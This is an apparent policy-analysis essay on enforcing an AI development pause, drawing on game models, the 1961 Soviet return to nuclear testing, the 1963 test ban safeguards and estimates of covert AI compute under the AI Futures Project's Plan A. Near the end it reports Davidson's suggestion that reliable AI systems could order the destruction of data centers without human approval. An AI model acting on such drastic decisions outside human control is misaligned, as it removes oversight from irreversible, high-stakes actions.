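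This is the same result as in the earlier example where the cheater stayed at 0.3 of normal speed. A victim state with far more compute can lose its head start, return to work without any special effort and still win. If only the final result mattered, the follower's cheating in this baseline would achieve nothing decisive, so Gan concedes that the main game needs an extra assumption, that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A cheater might use that lead to break into the leader's networks or gain a military advantage before the leader catches up.

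A near-equal cheater does not slow down in the same way. It can keep most of its lead after the victim state restarts at normal speed, so the victim must make a larger effort than the cheater to close the gap. Mobilization matters most when the two sides are nearly equal, which is also when the time to detect cheating is shortest.

### Adding a surge to the game

In Gan's model, the victim state responds to cheating by restarting its program, but it does not mobilize. Restarting gives both countries the payoffs of an ordinary race.

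Suppose the cheater expects a surge to reduce its payoff from 1.0 to 0.6, which is what a country gets if it stands still while its rival advances. The chance of detection needed for deterrence would fall from 32 to roughly 27 percent, and the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 to about 5.6 months. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the agreement would last until about month 24 instead of month 18.9.

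That is a gain of about five months, nearly as much as Gan gets when both countries do the same safety research during the pause. That research extends the agreement to month 25.5. Both figures depend on the same invented payoffs. Unlike safety research, a surge could also raise the 40 percent chance of catastrophe for both countries by speeding up the race.

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler game that depends directly on the cheater's chance of winning. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. Cheating then fails to pay if

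value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and a race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a country should cheat only if it expects to have at least a 74 percent chance of winning. They argue that quick detection would keep the chance close to 50 percent, because the other side would respond before the cheater had gained much. They also assume that the victim state only joins an unrestricted race. If it mobilized successfully, the cheater's chance could fall below 50 percent, and cheating would not be worthwhile even for a country that valued winning twice as much as the agreement.

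## The 1961 return to nuclear testing and the problem of staying ready

How fast a victim state can respond depends on what it has kept in working order during the period of restraint. In September 1961 the Soviet Union ended a halt in nuclear testing that had lasted nearly three years. The United States resumed underground testing about two weeks later, but it took almost eight months to begin its main series of atmospheric tests. Because the Soviet Union had announced its return to testing, the United States lost no time on detection, and nearly all of its delay came from deciding and preparing.

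### A halt without a treaty

The governments involved each declared the halt separately. On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to a suspension, and Soviet tests continued until November 3, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). William Ogle led the test division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and four colleagues finished his history after he died.

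Eisenhower extended the American suspension to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse. On December 29 he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Five days later Khrushchev pledged that the Soviet Union would not test unless Western nations did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

France, a NATO member that had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. The Soviet negotiator in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that further French tests might compel his country to resume testing. Moscow could therefore argue that the condition in Khrushchev's pledge no longer held, although neither the United States nor Britain had resumed.

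On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced by radio that it would test again. No treaty banned testing, but the Soviet Union was abandoning its own conditional pledge not to test, with two days' notice. The United States had been free to test since the start of 1960, as long as it announced the resumption first. Kennedy said in *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the end of the moratorium left the United States to decide what its own interests required.

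None of the declarations prohibited preparing for tests, and Soviet preparation was what put the United States at a disadvantage.

### Forty-five tests in sixty-five days

The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in the 65 days from September 1. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT. American estimates of the largest ranged from 58 to 63 megatons.

No country could prepare a series like that in a few weeks. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate of September 7, judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided to resume testing in late July, but that work at the test sites had been under way for many months. American intelligence learned of the announcement before the broadcast. The warning gave officials time to start drafting a press statement, according to a State Department note.

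On September 3 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests without new inspections. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs over the next two days, and on September 5 Kennedy ordered underground tests. "They had spit in our eye three times," he told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations. The first American test followed in Nevada on September 15. The White House statement, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, said the explosion had a low yield and produced no fallout.

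### Why Nevada took weeks

Several other programs had kept people at the Nevada Test Site during the moratorium, working on nuclear engines for rockets and missiles, peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, and ways of detecting underground tests. In the process, contractors had built eight or ten sites that could take a full-scale explosion. By August 1961 the site had about 20,000 feet of tunnel and four vertical holes ready. Most of the experienced test staff had stayed with the laboratories.

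Ogle's editors call this a lucky result of other work, since very little of it came from planning for a Soviet breakout. They conclude that people and equipment are likely to remain available only if they are used for closely related and clearly useful work in the meantime.

The United States was less ready than the early date of its first test suggests. General Betts, who directed weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the laboratories that meeting the schedule mattered more than the measurements. In August he had estimated that only the first few shots, perhaps four, were reasonably sure to produce useful data. There was no guarantee of enough cable for the rest, and suppliers were delivering it months late.

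The AEC had also spent its construction money on tunnels, but the weapon designers turned out to need vertical holes. The first explosions contaminated the tunnels with radioactivity. By November the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, doubted that the tunnels could handle more than a very few tests of 100 kilotons a year. The real response delay was therefore longer than the sixteen days between the Soviet announcement and the first American explosion.

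### Why the Pacific took months

The largest bombs were too powerful to test in Nevada. Joint Task Force 7, a military and scientific organization, had run the earlier tests in the Pacific. But from 1959 officials considered atmospheric testing so unlikely that they gave it little attention and even less money, and that August they dissolved the task force's scientific group. Ogle thinks this was possibly the most serious step in winding down the country's ability to test in the atmosphere.

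In January 1961, 22 of the last 24 people at the task force's headquarters left. A study had concluded that the Defense Department could preserve the necessary know-how by keeping "a live file of plans". The task force ceased to exist on June 30, two months before the Soviet announcement.

The United States therefore had to assemble a new task force, with new ships and aircraft. It also needed a new test site, because the old proving ground at Eniwetok lay in a United Nations trust territory, which made testing there politically awkward. The government arranged to use Christmas Island, a British possession.

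Kennedy was also in no hurry. He ordered preparations on November 2, two months after the first Soviet test, and gave final approval only the following March. Ogle describes him as stalling throughout. The National Security Council recommended being ready by April 1, apparently because the rockets for high-altitude tests would not be ready until about June and Kennedy wanted the operation finished within three months. Tests with bombs dropped from aircraft could probably have started earlier. The main series, Operation Dominic, ran from April to November 1962, according to ICAAD.

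The United States still moved faster than its officials had expected. Betts gave the first two estimates below in May 1961, and the Defense Department gave the third that November.

| Kind of test | Estimated preparation time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A few simple underground tests in Nevada | 1–3 months | First test 16 days after the Soviet announcement |
| A full atmospheric series overseas | 18–24 months, or somewhat less for a simplified test | Began almost 8 months after the announcement, and less than 6 after the order to prepare |
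| Three high-altitude tests | 12–18 months | All three completed in just over 11 months |

Planners saved time by having aircraft drop all 24 bombs tested at Christmas Island, which avoided the need for an elaborate test site. The government also accepted a good deal of failure. The rocket for one high-altitude test blew up a minute after launch and scattered debris over Johnston Island, and another test succeeded only on the fourth attempt.

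Peacetime estimates of a response delay may therefore be too long, because they assume that people will keep working as usual. A cheater that relied on them could expect more time than it would get.

### What the Soviet Union gained

The tests gave the Soviet Union little immediate military advantage. According to the September intelligence estimate, new designs were very unlikely to become usable weapons within the next few months. On August 31 the White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail" and said the president was entirely confident in the size of the American stockpile.

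In his address of March 2, 1962, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said the series had not by itself given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. The giant bomb seemed too heavy for Soviet missiles, and the United States was still unmatched in smaller weapons.

But Kennedy also listed substantial Soviet gains. More than half the tests had served to develop new weapons, and the Soviet Union had learned to get more explosive power from lighter warheads. It had carried out 30 tests of a megaton or more, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium. Some high-altitude explosions had shown how a nuclear blast affects radar and communications, which American engineers needed to know to design missile defenses. Kennedy expected Soviet laboratories to spend two or three years analyzing the data before another series. If the United States stood still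 during that time, he said, its ability to deter an attack could be in serious danger.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the AEC were more worried than Kennedy and believed the Soviet Union was gaining too fast. They were not impartial, since the Joint Chiefs had wanted to resume testing as early as February 1961. Kennedy's judgment is more credible because he badly wanted to avoid atmospheric tests and approved them anyway. He thought the knowledge the Soviet Union had gained would become dangerous only if nobody responded for several years, so the United States could tolerate an eight-month delay.

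### Kennedy's argument about standby

In the same address, Kennedy explained why he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Some people had suggested a new moratorium during which the United States would stay constantly ready to test. He replied that "we cannot keep top-flight scientists concentrating" on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories alert while they wait for another country to break an agreement. He said this was especially true "in a society of free choice", presumably because scientists there can leave for more interesting work. His administration had studied the idea thoroughly and "found it impossible of execution".

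The fate of the Pacific task force seems to support Kennedy's argument, but it is a weak test because officials deliberately dismantled the force to save money on a kind of testing they thought had no future. The Nevada staff stayed because they had other work, so his argument is strongest for people whose only job is to wait for testing to resume.

Even people who stay can lose some of their ability. In 1985 Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told a congressional panel that during the moratorium his laboratory had certified some weapons without testing them, because it trusted its calculations too much. Some failed when the laboratory later tested them. Thorn was arguing against a complete test ban, so he had a reason to stress the failures, but he was also admitting his own laboratory's mistakes. A paused program can have problems that its staff discover only after they restart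 it.

The Soviet Union had prepared a large series of tests during the halt. This suggests that a closed government can prepare more easily than an open one while an agreement lasts, because it can direct its scientists and keep the work out of the newspapers. It doesn't quite refute Kennedy, since getting ready for tests that leaders expect to hold within months is easier than staying ready for decades.

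### The safeguards of 1963

Negotiations for a complete ban stalled over inspections, which governments wanted because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). On August 5 the three governments instead signed a Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

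The Joint Chiefs could have sunk the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. They supported it on conditions, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The administration promised four safeguards:

1. a vigorous program of underground tests;
2. strong weapons laboratories;
3. readiness to resume tests promptly in the atmosphere and the other prohibited environments;
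4. better means of monitoring other countries' tests.

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The third safeguard came close to what Kennedy had called impossible a year and a half earlier. It was more realistic this time because the laboratories had underground tests to work on, and only the part of the organization specific to atmospheric testing had to wait.

Even that part took a lot of equipment and people. The Air Force turned several NC-135 jets into flying laboratories, modified B-52 bombers to drop test weapons, and kept a fleet of aircraft to sample radioactive clouds. A special wing at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico stayed ready to fly the missions. It occasionally held realistic exercises, which took many laboratory staff away from their other work.

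The program lasted about twelve years. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less and less likely, supporters found it harder to justify the program's funding, and even Senator Henry Jackson, one of its firmest supporters, turned to more pressing matters. The program effectively ended in 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. Ten years later, Ogle's editors wrote that the armed forces had no expertise left in running atmospheric tests.

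The underground tests and the laboratories survived much better, because the government used them constantly. Monitoring was neglected for years before it recovered in the 1980s. The editors, who had spent much of their careers on nuclear tests, regretted losing the third safeguard. Yet neither superpower went back to atmospheric testing, so the United States never needed the capacity it gave up. Nobody can tell whether its readiness in the 1960s helped deter the Soviet Union or whether Soviet leaders were content to test underground.

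### Readiness looks like preparation

American officials also held back before August 1961 because they feared that drilling new test holes in Nevada would become public and look like a decision to test. Norman Ramsey, a physicist on the AEC's advisory committee, argued in July that digging holes would not harm the Geneva talks even if the world found out. He may have been right, but the AEC had still not authorized the drilling at the end of August.

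Seaborg had a similar worry after the Soviet tests began. He wrote that the Soviet Union had tried to portray the United States as continuously prepared to resume testing, and would use an almost immediate American test as proof.

The Soviet preparations were just as ambiguous. Kennedy treated them as evidence that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith, but the September intelligence estimate called them "contingent" and judged that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first. They had some reason to expect this, since the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy had publicly urged Kennedy to announce new tests, and a Gallup poll in July found Americans in favor by more than two to one. The Soviet Union could have begun preparing in case the United States resumed testing, then used the same work at the same sites to resume first.

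Suppose a country needs eight months to prepare a test series from scratch, but only one month if it has stayed ready. Its rival starts preparing as soon as it notices. The table shows how long the country that breaks the halt can test before its rival does.

| Who stayed ready? | Lead if preparations become visible after two months | Lead if they stay hidden until the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 2 months | 8 months |
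| Only the country that breaks the halt | 8 months | 8 months |
| Only its rival | None | 1 month |
| Both countries | 1 month | 1 month |

When preparations can stay hidden, a country that keeps itself ready to test cuts its rival's possible lead from eight months to one. But the same readiness would give that country an eight-month lead if it broke the halt itself while its rival was unready. The rival can't be sure which purpose the readiness serves, so it has good reason to get ready too.

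If both countries stay ready, neither can gain much by going first. But then either can end the halt within a month, which leaves little time for diplomacy in a crisis. The balance also depends on both countries staying equally ready. By 1961 the United States had let its Pacific organization disappear while the Soviet Union was preparing. This put the two countries in the most dangerous position in the table, though American leaders had not chosen it.

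A treaty can reduce the problem by allowing some of the activity it would otherwise forbid. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests. In 1978 the Carter administration decided that any complete ban should last only a few years and permit very small nuclear experiments, partly so that American staff could resume full testing when the ban expired. Such exceptions let both sides keep their people in practice openly, but also let them continue improving their weapons.

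Governments could also show each other what they have kept, so that a sudden increase would stand out. But this would expose their weaknesses. Daley makes this point about monitoring AI data centers, where an inspector could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

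## What a state could mobilize in AI

A country that discovered a covert AI project could respond first with chips already running. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and they could move some of these to research within weeks. Most other ways of speeding up research depend on factories, power lines or schools, which take years to expand. The table gives rough times for a country with a large AI industry, such as the United States.

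| Input | Time before it speeds up research | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that now serve customers | Weeks | Lost services and revenue, legal authority |
| Known but unused algorithms | Days to months | Testing; the cheater may have them too |
| AI systems that do research | Weeks, if the models already exist | Chips to run them and their experiments |
| Experienced researchers from other work | Weeks to months | Few people have the skills |
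| More chips from existing factories | Several months or longer | Memory, other customers' orders |
| New data centers and power supply | Four months at the fastest, usually one to three years | Electrical equipment, grid connections |
| New chip factories | Three years or more | Construction, specialized machines |
| New graduates | Four to ten years | Length of a degree |

### Moving chips from customers to research

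A chip in a working data center already has power, cooling and technicians. Companies routinely shift chips between training models and running them for customers, so shifting more would mostly require changing software and breaking contracts. A government would need the legal authority to order this, or enough money to persuade the companies.

The gain depends on how many chips were serving customers. In the AI Futures Project's figures for 2029, about half the world's AI chips are used for AI research. If the victim state had the same split, moving all its other chips to research would double its research compute. Progress would then be 1.4 times as fast if speed scales with the square root of compute, and twice as fast if speed is proportional to compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower. If the same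 relationship holds for increases, doubling compute would make progress 1.7 times as fast. All three figures exceed the surge multiplier of 1.33 that the victim state needed in the earlier example, where it detected the covert project after a year.

No government is likely to take every chip, because hospitals, banks and software companies would lose services they depend on. Taking half of the customers' chips would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, which may not be enough. Some of these chips are at smaller sites that are poorly suited to a very large training run, although they could still run experiments and AI systems that do research.

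If the agreement had banned most AI research, companies would probably have switched their research chips to serving customers as well. Taking those chips back would only restore the old research program, so only chips taken beyond those would count as mobilization.

### Buying more chips

Past crash programs suggest how much a state could spend on AI. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* calculates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, a share equal to about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo program reached 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. At the chip prices Epoch AI uses, the larger sum would buy roughly 5 million H100s a year.

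That would have added only around 60 percent to what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. After Sputnik, the government could multiply its space budget many times over because that budget was small. A government has less room to do the same in AI, because the industry already spends so much.

Manufacturers could not quickly fill such an order either. In 2026 the think tank IFP reported severe shortages at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, and at the main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. This memory is made of stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Some customers were offering twice the regular price. A government could give AI buyers priority over phone makers, but ordinary memory is a poor substitute for the high-bandwidth kind, and factories need time to switch from making one to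 making the other.

In a shortage, extra money mostly changes who gets the chips, but this could still help a victim state if the chips would otherwise go to the cheater. Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity in 2026 from the H200, which it had been making for China, to newer chips for American customers. IFP treats this as evidence that the H200 and the newer chips compete for the same factories. The United States could order a similar shift after a violation and get more chips months later without building a factory. Building one takes much longer. TSMC broke ground on its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

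### Buildings and electricity

In 2024, the company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, which was unusually fast. It started with an empty factory building, already had access to the chips, and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power at first. A government could waive permits to help other companies do the same, but the supply of turbines and suitable buildings is limited.

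*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Harris and Harris (2025) warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* that some of the infrastructure takes years to obtain and that American data centers rely on components made in China. If China were the cheater, it could stop selling those components just when the United States wanted to build faster.

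### People and algorithms

Education was a sensible part of the response to Sputnik because the Cold War lasted for decades. An AI race could be much shorter. In the earlier example, a cheater that raced openly after detection reached the decisive threshold in 13.5 months, before a new student could finish the second year of college. A victim state could admit foreign researchers faster than it could train its own, but most of the world's experienced AI researchers already have jobs at a few companies. Governments could get the quickest results by moving people from commercial products to research. They would be most useful if the agreement had let them keep doing related work, as the 1963 test ban let American weapons laboratories keep testing underground.

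Algorithms are an unreliable advantage because they can spread in a day. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, companies would publish their training code and new methods, and governments would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. A victim state could start using the forbidden methods as soon as the agreement ended, but the cheater could have been using them all along.

One of the plan's authors estimates that 38 percent of all AI progress would reach covert projects if research were public, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy. These are guesses, but the difference is large enough to affect the cheater's head start. Governments could reduce that head start by encouraging algorithms that work well only with very large amounts of compute, since a covert project would benefit little from them.

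### AI systems that do research

AI systems that do research can join a surge much faster than people can. Once a company has trained a capable system, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, judged that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 5, 2026).

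If AI can speed up research this much within about a year, a surge no longer has to wait for new students. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company. Readers can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The doubling raises the speed of a normal program, so it isn't a surge multiplier, and a cheater with similar models would benefit too.

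The side that can run more copies of its AI researchers, and more experiments for them, has the advantage. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that a shortage of compute for experiments will limit even a very large AI workforce. A thousand extra AI researchers are of little use if they are all waiting for chips to test their ideas. If the objection is right, AI researchers make a country's stock of chips more important, and moving chips from customers to research would let the country both run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas.

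### How large a covert project might be

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives the most detailed public estimates of hidden compute. In it, the United States and China adopt an agreement called Plan A in 2030. They locate nearly all existing AI chips, move them to data centers that each side can inspect, and at first pause the development of stronger AI.

In one branch of the scenario, China cheats with a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has roughly 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. The project would therefore have 0.25 percent of the world's AI compute, or the equivalent of 0.5 percent of the compute used for AI research.

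This is a fairly small project by the group's own estimates. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it prepared competently for a year before the agreement. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the branch. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, uses a figure of 1.5 percent in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), just above the top of the range.

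The estimate describes what China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might still strongly suspect a violation, much as Western governments suspected the Soviet germ weapons program without being able to prove it. The 1.5 million figure also does not account for inspectors finding the project later.

Past chip smuggling makes the smaller figure plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. They were evading American export controls, which is easier than evading a joint inspection system. The smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the time, but the same quantity would be a tiny share of the world's total by 2029.

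The next table shows how many times slower the covert project would be than several larger efforts. The middle column of speeds extends the sixfold estimate to other ratios, although the source of that estimate studied only a tenfold cut.

| Comparison | Ratio of compute | Proportional returns | Sixfold slowdown per tenfold cut | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 hidden chips against all AI research worldwide | 1 to 200 | 200 times slower | 62 times | 14 times |
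| 1.5 million hidden chips against all AI research worldwide | 1 to 67 | 67 times slower | 26 times | 8 times |
| Covert project against a leading company before the deal | 1 to 30 | 30 times slower | 14 times | 5.5 times |

A scenario author gave the ratio in the last row in a reply to readers of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. It is probably the fairest comparison, because rival companies repeat much of one another's work and their chips are not pooled in a single program. It also roughly reproduces the scenario's timing. Without an agreement, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) would arrive about a year after 2030, while the covert project takes about 14 years, until around 2044.

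At a fourteenth of normal speed, 15 months of hidden work gives the cheater a head start of only about one standard month. The victim state in the earlier example could then overtake the cheater by working 6 percent faster than normal. The same author estimates a chance of around 10 percent that, before 2040, such a project would secretly build AI that outperforms top human experts. He estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the agreement will collapse or seriously weaken by then.

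### When the cheater uses its declared chips too

The covert project is slow because it is hidden. Once the agreement has collapsed, the cheater can also use the far larger number of chips it had declared to inspectors. Just before Plan A begins, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 8 percent, according to a footnote in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the world total is 200 million H100-equivalents, the United States has 160 million and China has 16 million. The 500,000 hidden chips then add only 3 percent to what China already has.

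The cheater's head start therefore depends on its hidden chips, and most of the race that follows depends on the declared chips. In the table's scenario, both countries devote all their chips to research after China cheats. The last column gives the largest head start, as a share of the distance to the decisive threshold, that the United States could overcome if both countries had started level.

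| Division of compute | United States to China | American speed advantage, proportional returns | American speed advantage, square-root returns | Largest head start the United States could overcome, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, before the agreement | 80 to 8 | 10 times | 3.2 times | 68% |
| AI supercomputers in a 2025 dataset | 75 to 15 | 5 times | 2.2 times | 55% |
| Plan A, in 2040 | 35 to 20 | 1.75 times | 1.3 times | 24% |

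The second row uses the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers only large systems. The third row shows how much an agreement could change the result by redistributing compute. China would want a larger share of compute as a condition of joining, but each increase in its share makes an American surge less threatening to China.

China would be in a worse position as the victim. If the United States cheated and then raced with all its chips, China would be slower under any of these divisions, even if the United States had no head start. China would have a chance of winning only if the United States held back or lost some of its compute.

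### Agreements that let compute grow

Plan A restricts new algorithms but lets both countries keep building data centers. It aims for AI to improve mostly through more compute, because a covert project can copy an algorithm much more easily than it can acquire millions of chips. More compute would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as running large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow.

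The covert project would fall further behind as declared compute grew. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts about 99 percent of relevant compute in large data centers that countries could declare. The first set of monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

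But the growing stock of chips would also be available for a race. Forethought calculates from the scenario's growth rates that compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Both the victim state and the cheater could then mount an enormous surge in a few weeks.

### Agreements that cap, consolidate or dismantle it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, has drafted a more restrictive agreement. Members would move their AI chips into a smaller number of declared data centers, where inspectors could check that the chips were used only for permitted work. No unmonitored site could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat the largest training runs of that year.

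Consolidation alone leaves the victim state with most of its surge capacity, since its chips are still in working data centers. The cheater also keeps its declared chips. A cap on total compute prevents either side from entering the race with a hundred times as many chips as it had at the start, but it may also idle the factories that would make more. If the factories' engineers leave, the victim state has to rely on its existing chips for a long time.

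A commenter on *AI 2040* went further and proposed that both countries destroy a large part of their chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that equip those factories. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again. The victim state could not then surge in time to answer a cheater, because its response delay would be longer than most covert projects need.

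One of the scenario's authors replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips matters little under Plan A but could matter a lot in such a world. By 2040 it might have made algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The commenter thought spies would probably find it first and that other countries would bomb it. He added that chips may last only about five years in use, so a project that couldn't replace them would shrink. His plan therefore depends on espionage and force instead of mobilization.

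### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, calls the unused capacity under Plan A "dry tinder". His main worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software and each improvement speeds up the next. Plan A would halt this process just before it began, then add far more compute. If the agreement failed, the explosion would be much faster than if there had been no agreement.

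Davidson assumes that ten times as much compute makes the process five times faster. A hundredfold increase in compute by 2033 would make it 25 times faster, and a further hundredfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster in total. Progress that once took a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If speed instead grew with the square root of compute, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

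This would greatly reduce the value of a rapid response. At 25 times normal speed, a cheater covers the 18 standard months of the earlier example in 22 days. If the victim state needed three weeks to redirect its chips, the cheater would be almost finished before the victim started, even if the victim had more chips. With no growth in compute, a three-week delay would set the victim back by only three weeks of normal progress.

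A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that research could speed up this much. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. Compressing a year into a day would require a way around nearly every such delay. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 600, which also applies an estimate about tenfold changes to a ten-thousandfold one. But even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would cut the 18-month race to under two months.

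Davidson prefers to start by stopping the growth of compute while allowing slow progress in software. Governments could later let compute grow if their inspection systems proved reliable, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centers they had already built. He accepts that software leaks to covert projects more easily and that improving AI through software may be less safe. The AI Futures Project has since listed, among its ideas for further work, a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, which it says might be easier to enforce.

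### Chips that the rival can destroy

Plan A already addresses the dry-tinder problem by proposing to put new American data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If either side broke the agreement, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centers. Each country would keep a separate stock of older chips, in proportion to what it had before the agreement.

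A victim state that destroyed the new compute would be choosing restoration over mobilization. Both countries would return to roughly their earlier positions, though they would keep what they had learned in the meantime. By Davidson's figures, the American advantage in compute, less than 2 to 1 in 2040, would rise to 10 to 1.

That gives the United States a reason to carry out the threat if China cheats, but it gives China a reason not to carry it out if the United States cheats. Davidson concentrates on the second case. If China carried out the threat, it would lose its own data centers and fall further behind a rival that might already have saved a copy of its best model. China would destroy the data centers only if its leaders were convinced that an uncontrolled AI was more dangerous than losing the race.

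Davidson also doubts that either country could act fast enough, since a few days of detection and debate might be too long. To stop the loser from rebuilding, they would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then could make up most of the economy. Companies would resist this far more than Nvidia has resisted export controls. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval.

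Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, compares the arrangement with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but a dangerous advance in AI may be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A government might therefore fail to respond to a real violation, or destroy its rival's data centers for an unrelated advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that research transparency and the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. He invited critics to propose a better way of making those decisions.

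## Whether the prospect of mobilization deters cheating

The prospect of mobilization deters a state from cheating only if that state expects the victim to mobilize and sees no better way to avoid this than keeping the agreement. Tirpitz did not expect Britain to pay for so many ships, and Khrushchev's boasts prompted an American missile build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. Japan in the 1930s is a better test because its naval planners expected an American response, yet they went ahead and hid what they were building.

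### Japan's hidden battleships

The naval treaty signed in Washington in 1922 allowed Japan three capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every five in the American or British fleet. Many Japanese nationalists resented this. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, walked out of a new naval conference in London in January 1936, and was free of all treaty limits from the start of 1937. It then built two giant battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, and concealed them as a cheater would, although they broke no agreement.

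Japan's planners knew they could not win a race in numbers, so they aimed for ships too powerful for the United States to match. In 1936 the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Captain Fred Rogers, reported secret testimony by Japan's navy minister that ships of a new kind would give "an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality", in a passage reprinted by the naval history site NavWeaps. According to Warrior Maven, the Japanese navy believed that the United States would never build battleships too large for the Panama Canal, and calculated that this would limit them to about 60,000 tons. The canal's locks were 110 feet wide, too narrow for the *Yamato*, which was more than 127 feet wide according to a documentary broadcast by KQED.

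Japan kept its naval plans secret to prevent an early American response. In April 1938 the Japanese news agency Domei said, in a dispatch carried by the newspaper report *Navy Strength*, that a country with a weaker navy had to keep its plans secret.

Japan had good reason to expect a response. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in London limiting battleships to 35,000 tons. Its "escalator clause" allowed them to exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside the treaty did so, or if their national security required it. A 1937 State Department telegram describes a British plan to ask Tokyo not to do anything that would lead other powers to invoke the clause.

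On February 5, 1938, the three governments formally asked Japan what it was building. In its note, quoted in *Text of Notes*, Britain acknowledged that Japan had never joined the 1936 treaty and requested an answer by February 20. *Time* wrote that the governments had heard of 46,000-ton battleships. Japan refused a week later, saying in a reply excerpted in a chronology on ibiblio that exchanging information would do nothing for fair disarmament without limits on the number of ships.

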